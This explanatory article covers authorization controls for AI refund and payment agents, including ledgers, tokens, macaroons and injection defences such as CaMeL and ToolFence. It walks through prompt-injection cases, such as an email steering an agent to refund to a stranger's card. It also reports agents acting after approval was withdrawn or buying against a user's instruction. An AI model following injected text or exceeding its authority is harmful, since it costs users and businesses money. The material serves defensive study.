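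A key prevents a second payment but may not reveal whether the first one happened, which leaves it unclear whether the ledger should release the reserved $100. If the ledger releases the money after the timeout, with $4,900 already paid, another customer could get the $100. If the original refund then completes, the retailer has again paid $5,100. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes tests that detect this mistake, including experiments that crash the software partway through a payment.

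The safe rule is to hold the reservation until the payment system reports what happened, though a few lost replies can then tie up much of a small cap. Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire when the budget runs low, but for a refund this is safe only if the service never sent the request or the payment system guarantees that it will no longer carry out the request.

Revocation has a similar limit. If a manager withdraws the agent's authority one second after it sends a refund request, the withdrawal blocks a retry, but only the payment system can cancel the request already sent, if it offers cancellation. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of the grant authorized each request, so that the retailer can later tell whether a refund was sent before or after the withdrawal.

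### Checking authority at the moment of payment

An agent may look up an approval, spend a minute preparing the refund, and send it after the approval is no longer valid. Usage control already allows rights to be rechecked during use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops a stricter rule for agents, commit-time authorization, which requires the system to establish authority at the moment the effect becomes permanent.

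Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product executed something the approval did not cover, such as the approved command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is across agent products.

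For a refund, commit-time authorization would require all of the following when the money moves:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it, such as the order's price, have not changed.
- Any earlier step it depends on has finished.
- The amount, order and card are exactly those that the person approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the conversation or workflow that produced the request.

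A single approval has to meet every condition on the list. For example, a manager might approve a $450 refund, approve it again after the order changes, and then withdraw the second approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second names the current version of the order, and pay the refund even though no approval in force covers that version.

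If different services handle approvals and payments, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for that exact refund. The paying service uses it up in the same database transaction as the write. A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval, so one that lasts ten seconds can authorize a refund up to ten seconds after the withdrawal. A retailer that pays through an outside company can't include that company's systems in its own database transaction. It can use up the reservation just before sending the refund, but then has to treat a missing reply as an unknown outcome.

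Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice a change by themselves. In 36 runs per model, someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, those figures fell to one and zero, but two less capable models still completed the task without authority in 10 and 15 runs. Notices are clearly worth sending, but an approval may be withdrawn after the model's last check, and then only a check at the point of payment can stop the refund.

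An agent can score well on ordinary measures of success while making unauthorized changes. On three customer-service tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the account's permission just before the first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 runs that had no check at the point of change. The benchmark's official scorer gave full credit each time because it compared only the final database. With the check in place, none of the unauthorized changes went through.

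The extra approval logic added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Contention was a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, one succeeded and 15 failed, because each request was valid only for the version of the record it had read. Handling a daily total this way would reject many legitimate refunds on a busy afternoon. The reservation ledger avoids this because it checks only whether enough money remains, not whether the total has changed.

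Changing an instruction does not have to cancel every permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a way to record which permissions depend on which facts. In its example, a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, then changes one passenger's date. The new fare is $120, above the authorized $100, so the agent must ask for a higher limit for that passenger but can still book the other flight.

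### Rules about earlier events

Some conditions depend on earlier events rather than on a running total. A retailer may require the agent to look up an order before refunding it, or forbid it from emailing customer records after it has read a suspicious attachment. The best-known system for such rules is the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS). *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, now called FORGE.

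PCAS records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before a tool call runs, the system finds the message that led to it, waits until the graph contains everything behind that message, and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission. The rules are in Datalog, a database language that can follow links of any length. With the names changed for clarity, one rule looks like this:

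```
FromOutside(e) :- OutsideText(e).
FromOutside(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), FromOutside(f).

Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), FromOutside(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines mark outside text and everything it influenced, directly or through other events. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if both outside text and secret data influenced it. Checking the email's arguments alone would not show whether to block it, because the same email is harmless when no secret data influenced it.

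The reported benefits vary by test. *Before the Tool Call* reports that the original PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The current version gives results for individual benchmarks. On simulated customer service, where the rules included tracking each order's original payment method, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Agents blocked from taking a wrong action apparently often found the right one, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

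In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an older model, the rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which blocked important actions whenever untrusted text was present, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and only 33.2% of ordinary tasks were completed. That policy would not work for the refund agent, because every refund begins with a message from a stranger.

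PCAS would not automatically solve the problem of the two $100 refunds. It waits for the events that may have influenced a tool call. A refund in another conversation isn't one of them, so it may not be in the graph yet. A daily cap would still need the reservation ledger. PCAS also can't control actions that bypass the software it monitors.

Rules about the order of actions are common. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*FAVA*, 2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in public repositories and found at least one such rule in 90% of the projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. Their system, FAVA, uses a language model to turn instructions into a graph and a mathematical solver to check the graph. It made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, including all 190 built from recorded sequences of actions.

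Despite that average, FAVA has a serious weakness: it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless requests on the two largest benchmarks. Most cases in those benchmarks were harmful, so a program that denied every request would have scored 92.6% on one, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and 84.4% on the other, the same as FAVA. A retailer comparing such systems therefore needs to know what share of legitimate refunds each one blocks, as well as what share of bad ones.

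## Credentials limited to one task

With a check on each request, the agent's service account still has permission to issue any refund, and the check has to catch the bad ones. Another design gives the account no standing permission to issue refunds. The agent instead receives a short-lived credential when it has a particular refund to make. For the $64 refund on order 48213, this takes five steps:

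1. **Request.** The support software asks an issuer, a service that creates and signs credentials, for permission to refund the broken item.
2. **Issue.** The issuer looks up the order, applies the retailer's rules, and signs a credential for up to $64 to the card ending in 4417, valid for 60 seconds.
3. **Present.** The agent calls the refund tool and attaches the credential.
4. **Verify.** The refund service checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the order, amount and card in the call with those in the credential.
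5. **Expire.** After 60 seconds, the refund service rejects the credential.

A thief who copies this credential can send at most $64 at a time, and only to the customer's own card. With the standing key, the thief could send $10,000 at a time to any card until someone replaced the key.

The retailer's rules still have to run at step 2. If the issuer signed whatever the agent asked for, an attacker could use injected text to obtain a credential for $9,500 as easily as to request the refund.

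The expiry time also doesn't limit how often the agent uses the credential. An agent that presents it once a second could refund 60 × $64 = $3,840 before it expires. To prevent this, the refund service has to record each credential's identifier and accept each credential only once.

### Token exchange

OAuth is the usual internet standard for giving an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the application attaches to its requests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how software can exchange one token for another. In its example, a service exchanges a token it has received for one that works only at one other service and expires after a minute.

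The request can include two tokens. The subject token identifies the person the agent acts for, and the actor token identifies the agent. The new token can then name both:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-7731",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The customer's own token can also contain a `may_act` entry, which names a program that may act for the customer. The authorization server can use this entry to refuse an exchange requested by any other program.

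When one agent passes work to another, the new token can list the earlier agent inside the entry for the current one. Services must base access decisions only on the token's top-level entries and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as history. A retailer therefore couldn't use the list of earlier agents to refuse refunds that an outside agent had started.

The exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the customer's login may leave the refund token valid. A one-minute lifetime limits how long it can still be used. Ibrahim and Li object more generally that a token's contents stay fixed after issue while circumstances change. They prefer to record delegations in a central graph and evaluate them at each request, so a withdrawal can take effect before a token would have expired.

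Companies also represent the acting agent in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for tokens that cross company boundaries. The format would distinguish the registered application, the person who gives the authority and the agent that uses that authority.

### Acting as the user or for the user

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token names only the user, so the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both the agent and the user.

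The refund agent needs both its own identity and the customer's. Customers cannot issue refunds, so the agent needs its own role to do that. The customer's identity limits those refunds to orders the customer placed. Without that limit, the agent could refund anyone's order, which is the confused deputy problem.

Impersonating an employee is more dangerous. Suppose a manager uses the agent to prepare refunds above $200, and the agent acts as the manager. The approval system would receive only the manager's name, so the agent could approve its own refund and the log would record the manager's approval. With delegation, the approval system could reject any token that identifies an agent. Ibrahim and Li similarly argue that agents should have their own identities and act only under a user's delegation.

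### An amount and a payee in the token

Token exchange describes permissions with scopes, which are short labels such as `refunds`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), point out that scopes cannot express a request such as transferring 45 euros to one merchant. They add a field called `authorization_details`, which can contain an amount, a payee and other specifics. Combined with the two identities from token exchange, it gives the refund agent this credential:

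```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.retailer.example",
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "customer-7731",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796428860,
  "jti": "refund-48213-item-2",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://retailer.example/refund",
      "actions": ["issue_refund"],
      "identifier": "order-48213",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "64.00" },
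      "card": "ending 4417"
    }
  ]
}
```

`iss` names the issuer, and `aud` names the only service that should accept the credential. `iat` and `exp` are the issue and expiry times in seconds, and they are 60 seconds apart. `jti` is the identifier that the refund service records to prevent a second use. Because the issuer signs the whole credential, any change to the amount makes the signature invalid.

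The agent can request a credential with just an order number, and the retailer's issuer can fill in the price and card from the order database. Lodderstedt and colleagues similarly let the authorization server add details the application left out, such as which bank accounts a user selected. The server must also reject fields it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled `max_amuont` causes an error instead of producing a credential with no limit.

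The refund service still has to enforce these details. If it checked only the signature and expiry time, it would accept a $9,500 refund request made with this credential. The authorization server must make the details available to the service, but the retailer has to write the code that compares them with the request.

The standard also has no general way to determine whether one credential permits less than another. Removing an item from `actions` reduces the agent's authority, but removing `max_amount` increases it, so each company needs comparison code that understands its own fields. Applications also have no standard way to discover which fields a server expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, along with a standard error for requests with insufficient details.

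### Macaroons

Software normally has to ask the authorization server for a narrower OAuth token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and each request must satisfy all of them.

The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Each code becomes the key for the next caveat:

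```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "credential 5521")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 48213")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "card = ending 4417")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 89.00")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= 64.00")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "time < 14:05:00")
```

Only the refund service has K. It computes the codes up to `s3` and gives the support software the text of the caveats and only the last code, `s3`. The support software has the broken item's price, $64, so it adds the last two caveats and passes the text and `s5` to the agent.

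The agent would need `s3` to remove the $64 limit, and it cannot compute `s3` from `s5`. It could add a caveat such as `amount <= 9500.00`, but the $64 caveat would still apply. The refund service verifies the macaroon by recomputing the chain from K, comparing the last code with the one in the macaroon, and testing every caveat against the request.

This protection depends on keeping `s3` away from the agent. An agent that held the $89 macaroon could use it instead of the narrower one, so trusted software has to add the caveats before it gives the agent a macaroon.

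A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof from the approval system that a manager agreed to the $450 refund on a $600 order. Birgisson and colleagues designed these third-party caveats for uses including logins, group membership and audits.

Creating a macaroon takes so little computation that one can last only seconds. The main technical drawback of macaroons is that verifying them requires K, so only the refund service can do it. In the slides *Macaroons*, Madden (2024) also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, although their caveats can contain OAuth fields such as the audience and expiry time. The refund service tests caveats separately for each request, so it still needs a record of which macaroons the agent has used.

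Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects an agent's scope by how well it matches the meaning of the task, then uses macaroons to pass that scope to later agents. The macaroons prevent those agents from widening the scope, but they can't correct one that was too broad at the start.

### How much task-based scoping removes

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software can choose the right permissions from a description of the task. The data were 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it required, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

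Noyan gave each permission one to three points for risk. Four permissions counted three points, eight counted two and three counted one, so an agent with all 15 had a risk score of 31. The system combined three layers:

- A fixed list of permissions for each department, which serves as a role.
- A classifier that reads the task description and predicts which permissions it needs. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks.
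- Fixed rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests.

On the other 100 tasks, the layers produced these results:

| Layers in use | Risk score removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department list only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department list and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Choosing permissions by task removed about three times as much risk as choosing them by department, but it also broke more than a fifth of the tasks. The risk measure counts the removal of needed permissions as an improvement too, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The small gain from adding the department list to the classifier came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

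Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for enforcing the system in a real company: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to reach 0.90. No configuration met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission but granted more permissions that tasks didn't need. With 100 test tasks, the classifier's 21% has an uncertainty range of roughly 14% to 30%.

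These results are weak evidence about attacks because every task was legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker influences the task description. This is a serious problem for the refund agent, whose task descriptions come from customers. Without the classifier, the rules against risky combinations removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk in three departments, but they blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

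With the classifier alone, the average task kept about 4.9 of the 31 risk points. Only about 0.5 of those came from unneeded permissions, and most of the rest came from permissions the task required. Perfect scoping would remove the refund agent's access to payouts, for example, but the agent could still refund $9,500 to a stranger because its work requires permission to issue refunds.

Removing permissions reduces the kinds of damage an agent can do. None of Noyan's permissions includes an amount, so limiting the size of a refund requires a credential that contains the limit and a service that enforces it. Noyan also recommends splitting the permission to read a database, which accounted for 34% of the unneeded risk because one label covered both harmless and sensitive data.

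### Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses one-task credentials, called mandates, for shopping. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase of particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to verify both mandates, even where a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve it. Otherwise, the user approves limits in advance. For running shoes costing at most $120, the steps would be:

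1. The user signs open mandates, which contain the constraints and the agent's public key. An open Payment Mandate can limit the budget and the payment methods.
2. The agent finds a pair for $104 and gets a signed checkout from the merchant.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's constraints, and the company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment.

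Both closed mandates contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that a Payment Mandate therefore fails if it is used for a different checkout. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish. To prevent several purchases under one approval, it also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected. As written, this rule relies on the agent to follow it, so companies that don't trust the agent should keep their own record of used mandates.

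### A signed record of a wrong purchase

Mandates are good evidence of a transaction but weaker evidence that it was the right one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this criticism early on, noting that AP2's signatures do not prevent errors in the agent's earlier reasoning.

Aashis Luitel's *An AI agent spent your money* (Stuff, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel wants the retailer to check the task's limits at checkout, and notes that AP2 provides some of the necessary records but does not determine who bears the loss.

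AP2 requires merchants to check the user's constraints before completing a purchase, so the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) goes too far in calling it "no help when [the agent] buys something you didn't approve". If the retailer had required a mandate, the agent would have had none to present. But AP2 cannot help when a retailer accepts an ordinary access token instead.

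*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows that text in a product description can steer an agent towards a more expensive item while every signature and check remains valid. The mandates record what the agent bought but not whether the user would have wanted it.

AP2's security document already addresses part of this objection. According to Louck and colleagues, it calls preventing prompt injection infeasible and relies on constraints to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". They respond that the bound exists only if someone fills in the constraints. One of AP2's sample agents includes none, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. In that sample, the user confirms purchases and so has a chance to notice a wrong item.

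An AP2 budget limits how much an agent can spend but doesn't ensure that it buys the right item. A $120 budget limits the loss to $120, but the wrong shoes at $115 pass the same check as the right pair. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorize.

One of AP2's stated aims is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, but in the United States such evidence may not get a consumer's money back. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent exceeded what the consumer intended. Blocking a payment that exceeds the agent's limits is therefore much safer than proving afterwards that the agent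 broke them.

### Spending caps in wallets

Cryptocurrency owners can enforce a limit without a merchant's cooperation. In an ordinary wallet, whoever holds the private key can move everything. A smart-contract wallet puts the money under the control of a program on the blockchain, which can give the agent's key fewer rights than the owner's:

```
allow transfer if
    signed by agent_key
    and amount <= remaining_today
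then
    remaining_today = remaining_today - amount
```

The program keeps a running total, which a signed credential does not do. The blockchain processes transfers from the wallet in order, so two transfers cannot both spend the same remaining allowance.

Such a cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift only if it covered the token the agent gave away. The agent must also have no access to the owner's key, because it could use that key to raise the cap.

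Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats wallet controls as one part of a larger system that also includes identity, verification and audit records. Gong argues that such systems create value by letting people safely delegate more kinds of actions, rather than by giving agents as much autonomy as possible.

### Limits lost in translation

A limit on a permission can be lost before it reaches the service that acts on it. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, permission to send one summary to Alice became a credential for sending any mail to anyone.

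Zhou and Zhang state the condition that would prevent this:

```
α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

In words, every effect that the credentials and checks allow must be one that the approved policy permits. For the $64 refund, the symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | Up to $64 on order 48213, to card 4417 |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that implement it | The signed credential and the refund service's comparisons |
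| ℰ(M(P)) | Every effect those controls allow | Every refund the payment system would carry out |
| α | A translation of effects into the policy's terms | From "charge 91, 6,400 cents" to "order 48213, $64, card 4417" |
| ⟦P⟧ | Everything the policy permits | Refunds within those limits |

If the credential contained only "may issue refunds", the left side would include a $9,500 refund to card 0932. The right side does not, so the condition would fail. However, the condition only rules out excess access, so controls that blocked every refund would satisfy it even though they would be useless.

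The translation α can be wrong even when every component passes on the same number. If the policy stores a limit of 6,400 cents and the refund service reads it as 6,400 dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too high.

For rules about order or totals, both sides of the condition have to contain sequences of events. The user in the mail example permitted one message, so sending the summary to Alice twice breaks that policy, although either message alone would be allowed.

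Software can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a simple enough logical language, the translation misses no affected resource, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest describing each tool's effects in a contract that lists what it can access, send and change. Someone has to keep these contracts up to date. For example, the refund tool could start sending customer details to a survey company without any change to its name or arguments.

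The retailer's limit is most likely to go unenforced at the last step, because the agent's credential contains the $64 limit but the payment company's key permits refunds of any size. The refund service holds that key, so it is the last component that can apply the limit. The retailer can test the service by issuing a credential for $64 and then trying to refund $64.01, refund to another card, refund another order and use the credential a second time. The refund service should block all four requests before they reach the payment system.

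The condition doesn't cover whether the policy itself is right. If the issuer misunderstood the customer and approved a refund for the wrong order, the controls could preserve that policy perfectly and still send the money to the wrong person.

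## Checking a request against what the user asked for

Suppose a customer asks the support agent when a $180 lamp will arrive, and the agent refunds $150 to the card that paid for it. The refund goes to the right card, the amount is below both the order's price and the $200 threshold, and the day's total is far below the $5,000 limit. The refund satisfies every rule the retailer has written, so the only evidence that it is wrong is the customer's message, which didn't ask for a refund.

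Researchers have built two kinds of check that use this evidence. One derives rules from what the user asked for, before the agent reads anything written by outsiders. A question about a delivery date would produce rules that let the agent look up the order but not refund it. The other tracks the provenance of each value in the agent's request, meaning where it came from, so that a card number from a stranger's email can't end up in a refund.

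Like task-based scoping, both checks rely on the user's request being honest, so they give little protection when a dishonest customer writes it. The retailer still has to enforce its own limits.

The checks are better suited to tasks that an employee gives the agent. Suppose an employee types, "Refund $150 for the broken lamp on order 50617 to the replacement card in the customer's profile." The bank has closed the original card, and the retailer makes an exception to its card rule in such cases. The profile lists a card ending in 2280. The agent also reads an email, apparently from the customer, that asks for the money on a card ending in 0932, and it enters that card in the refund.

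### Rules compiled from the request

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that combines both checks. It handles the lamp refund in three stages.

First, a policy compiler turns the employee's request into a list of permitted calls. The compiler is a language model, but it sees only the request and the company's own tool definitions, so the email can't influence it. For this task, it might produce:

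```
allow issue_refund, once, where
    order_id = "50617"                     # stated in the request
    amount   = 150.00                      # stated in the request
    card     = card field of get_profile   # read during this task
    reason   = anything
```

Each argument has one of three bindings. A fixed argument must take its value from the request or a trusted company record. A derived argument must take its value from a particular tool's output during the current task. A free argument, such as the reason, can contain anything because it doesn't affect where the money goes. The company controls a separate list of sensitive arguments, which the compiler can't change.

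Second, when the agent proposes a refund, an evidence resolver ties the call to the current task, so an approval or card number left over from another task doesn't count.

Third, a runtime monitor made of ordinary code compares the call with the compiled rules:

| Part of the call | Proposed value | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | `issue_refund` | One use | Pass |
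| Order | 50617 | As in the request | Pass |
| Amount | $150 | As in the request | Pass |
| Card | Ending 0932 | The card that `get_profile` returned | Fail |

The rules derived from the task permit this function, order and amount. The only problem is the card's source, because 0932 came from the email and the profile contains 2280. The monitor denies the refund and tells the agent why, so the agent can try again with the right card. If the agent had never opened the profile, the check would fail closed, and the monitor would still deny the refund.

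The monitor also tracks the stage of the task and the number of uses left. It reserves each use the way the refund ledger reserves money, so a second identical refund would fail.

The compiler can't always predict every step. For example, the agent might discover that it needs a warranty record nobody mentioned. ToolFence sends an unplanned call like this to a second language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies it. If the model approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other.

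Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded in 21.2% of cases without a defence and in none with ToolFence. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

Most of these attacks are easier to catch than the changed card number because they require a tool that the user's task doesn't need. This is true of 524 of the 609 AgentDojo cases that Li and colleagues could classify. The other 85 change an argument to a tool the task does need. A filter that only removed irrelevant tools did noticeably worse on those 85, while ToolFence kept the attack success rate near zero in both groups.

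In a separate experiment on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes attacks through an agent's stored memory, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 24.0% without the argument bindings. Removing the review of unforeseen calls barely changed security, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. So a retailer that compiled rules once and never allowed additions would probably have an agent that gives up too often.

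### Approval for wider permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach but lets a language model revise the rules during the task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code checks every call. As in Cedar, it denies any call that no rule allows, and forbidding rules override allowing ones.

The revisions are risky because the model that proposes them reads tool results, including the email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions, to check whether each revision would allow any call that the old rules would not. If it wouldn't, the revision only narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the revision needs approval.

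If the rules already limit the refund to card 2280 and the email leads the model to add card 0932, the solver detects that the permission has widened and holds the change. But suppose the initial rules allow any card because the request didn't contain the number. Changing "any card" to "card 0932" narrows the permission, so it needs no approval, and a refund to 0932 would have passed even without the change. The solver guarantees that permissions don't widen unnoticed, but it can't check whether the initial permissions were right.

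The best protection against this is to review the initial rules as well as the revisions. No attacks succeeded in the manual version of the experiment, in which Shi and colleagues assume a reviewer who would never allow a payment tool without restricting the recipient.

The main results come from a harder test, in which the system approved every wider permission automatically, as a careless user might. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent read any outside text. Only 6% of revisions widened the permissions, which suggests that users would not often be asked for approval on tasks like these.

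### Keeping outside text out of the plan

The best-known system based on provenance is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces it to programmer Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the task and can trigger tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead.

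In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. For the lamp refund, it could be:

```python
profile = get_profile(order="50617")
email   = read_email(order="50617")
problem = quarantined_model("What is broken?", email)
issue_refund(order="50617", amount=150.00,
             card=profile.card, reason=problem)
```

The privileged model writes all four instructions before anyone opens the email. Text in the email can change `problem`, but it can't add a second refund or replace `profile.card`. An interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value depends on.

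A different plan might use the quarantined model to extract the customer's preferred card. The model would return 0932, and the steps would still run in the planned order. To stop this refund, CaMeL needs a policy that forbids sending money to a card taken from an email. The interpreter can enforce this policy because it tracks where the number came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example in which this tracking blocks a recipient address that an attacker has changed.

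Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policies halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking tests. Those tests resemble refunds more than the other AgentDojo tests do, so this is a serious drawback for the retailer. Results for CaMeL without the policies mainly show that an attacker can't change the plan, and provide less evidence about whether an attacker can change a card number.

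CaMeL also takes longer to run because the models may have to write and correct several programs. Li and colleagues, who developed a competing system, measured 81.7 seconds per task, almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase in text processed, with 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output for the median task.

Provenance tracking works only where it is complete. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by an instruction that did not run. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is high, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. They built a small programming language that labels every value, with computer-checked proofs that untrusted data can't influence protected results except through explicit exceptions.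 An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

Provenance can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Suppose one agent reads the customer's email and sends a summary to a refund agent. The refund agent treats the summary as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the injected instruction as if an employee had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. Text in a database made the last agent send job applicants' details to an outside address.

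Their remedy is to send instructions and outside data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never receives the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the two channels. The 0.2% figure is low because most attacks in the benchmark don't exploit the handover, but an attacker who knew about it would have good reason to exploit it.

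### Remembering where an instruction came from

CaMeL's fixed plan is a problem when the agent has to choose its next step based on what it finds. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, which lets the agent read outside text and change its plan but checks whether that text is being treated as authorization.

SARA first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects. A separate language model, called the probe, then checks whether the text of each tool result could prompt an action by itself, without judging whether the text is malicious. The probe doesn't see the user's goal. The email about the refund could prompt an action, so SARA records that an outsider proposed card 0932 as the `card` argument of `issue_refund`.

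From then on, SARA checks every call that would change something outside the agent. The call must fit the contract and follow from earlier successful steps, and each argument must come from the user, an authorized earlier step, or a harmless default. Card 0932 comes from none of these sources, so SARA rejects the refund.

An attacker might try to hide the number's origin by getting the agent to copy 0932 into the customer's notes and read it back later, so that it looks like a value from company records. SARA doesn't count this later appearance as support, because its earlier record of the email still applies. Without this rule, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%. ToolFence would instead block the change to the customer's profile, because the task didn't call for it.

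With GPT-4o-mini, SARA reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 15.79% to 0.06%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks with SARA, compared with 72.5% without protection and 40.9% with CaMeL. The agent and SARA's checks processed 1.91 times as much input text as an unprotected agent.

SARA has a gap that these results don't test. If the probe finds nothing that could prompt an action, the full review never starts. A $150 refund that an agent issued because it misunderstood a question about delivery would go unchecked. A refund prompted by the instruction in the email would also go unchecked if the probe overlooked that instruction. A retailer worried about its agent's own mistakes would need to run the full review on every refund.

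### A fixed policy and a model that fills in the facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets most of the rules before deployment and gives the language model a smaller job at runtime. The model fills in part of a short form about each proposed call, including entries such as where an argument came from. Ordinary code calculates the other entries and checks the completed form against the rules. For the lamp refund, the model should record that the card came from untrusted text, and the code would then deny the call.

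GPT-5.5 proposed the rules and revised them over ten rounds, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and known attacks. A solver searched for any combination of entries that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement would forbid. People also reviewed the rules before Zhang and colleagues froze them for testing.

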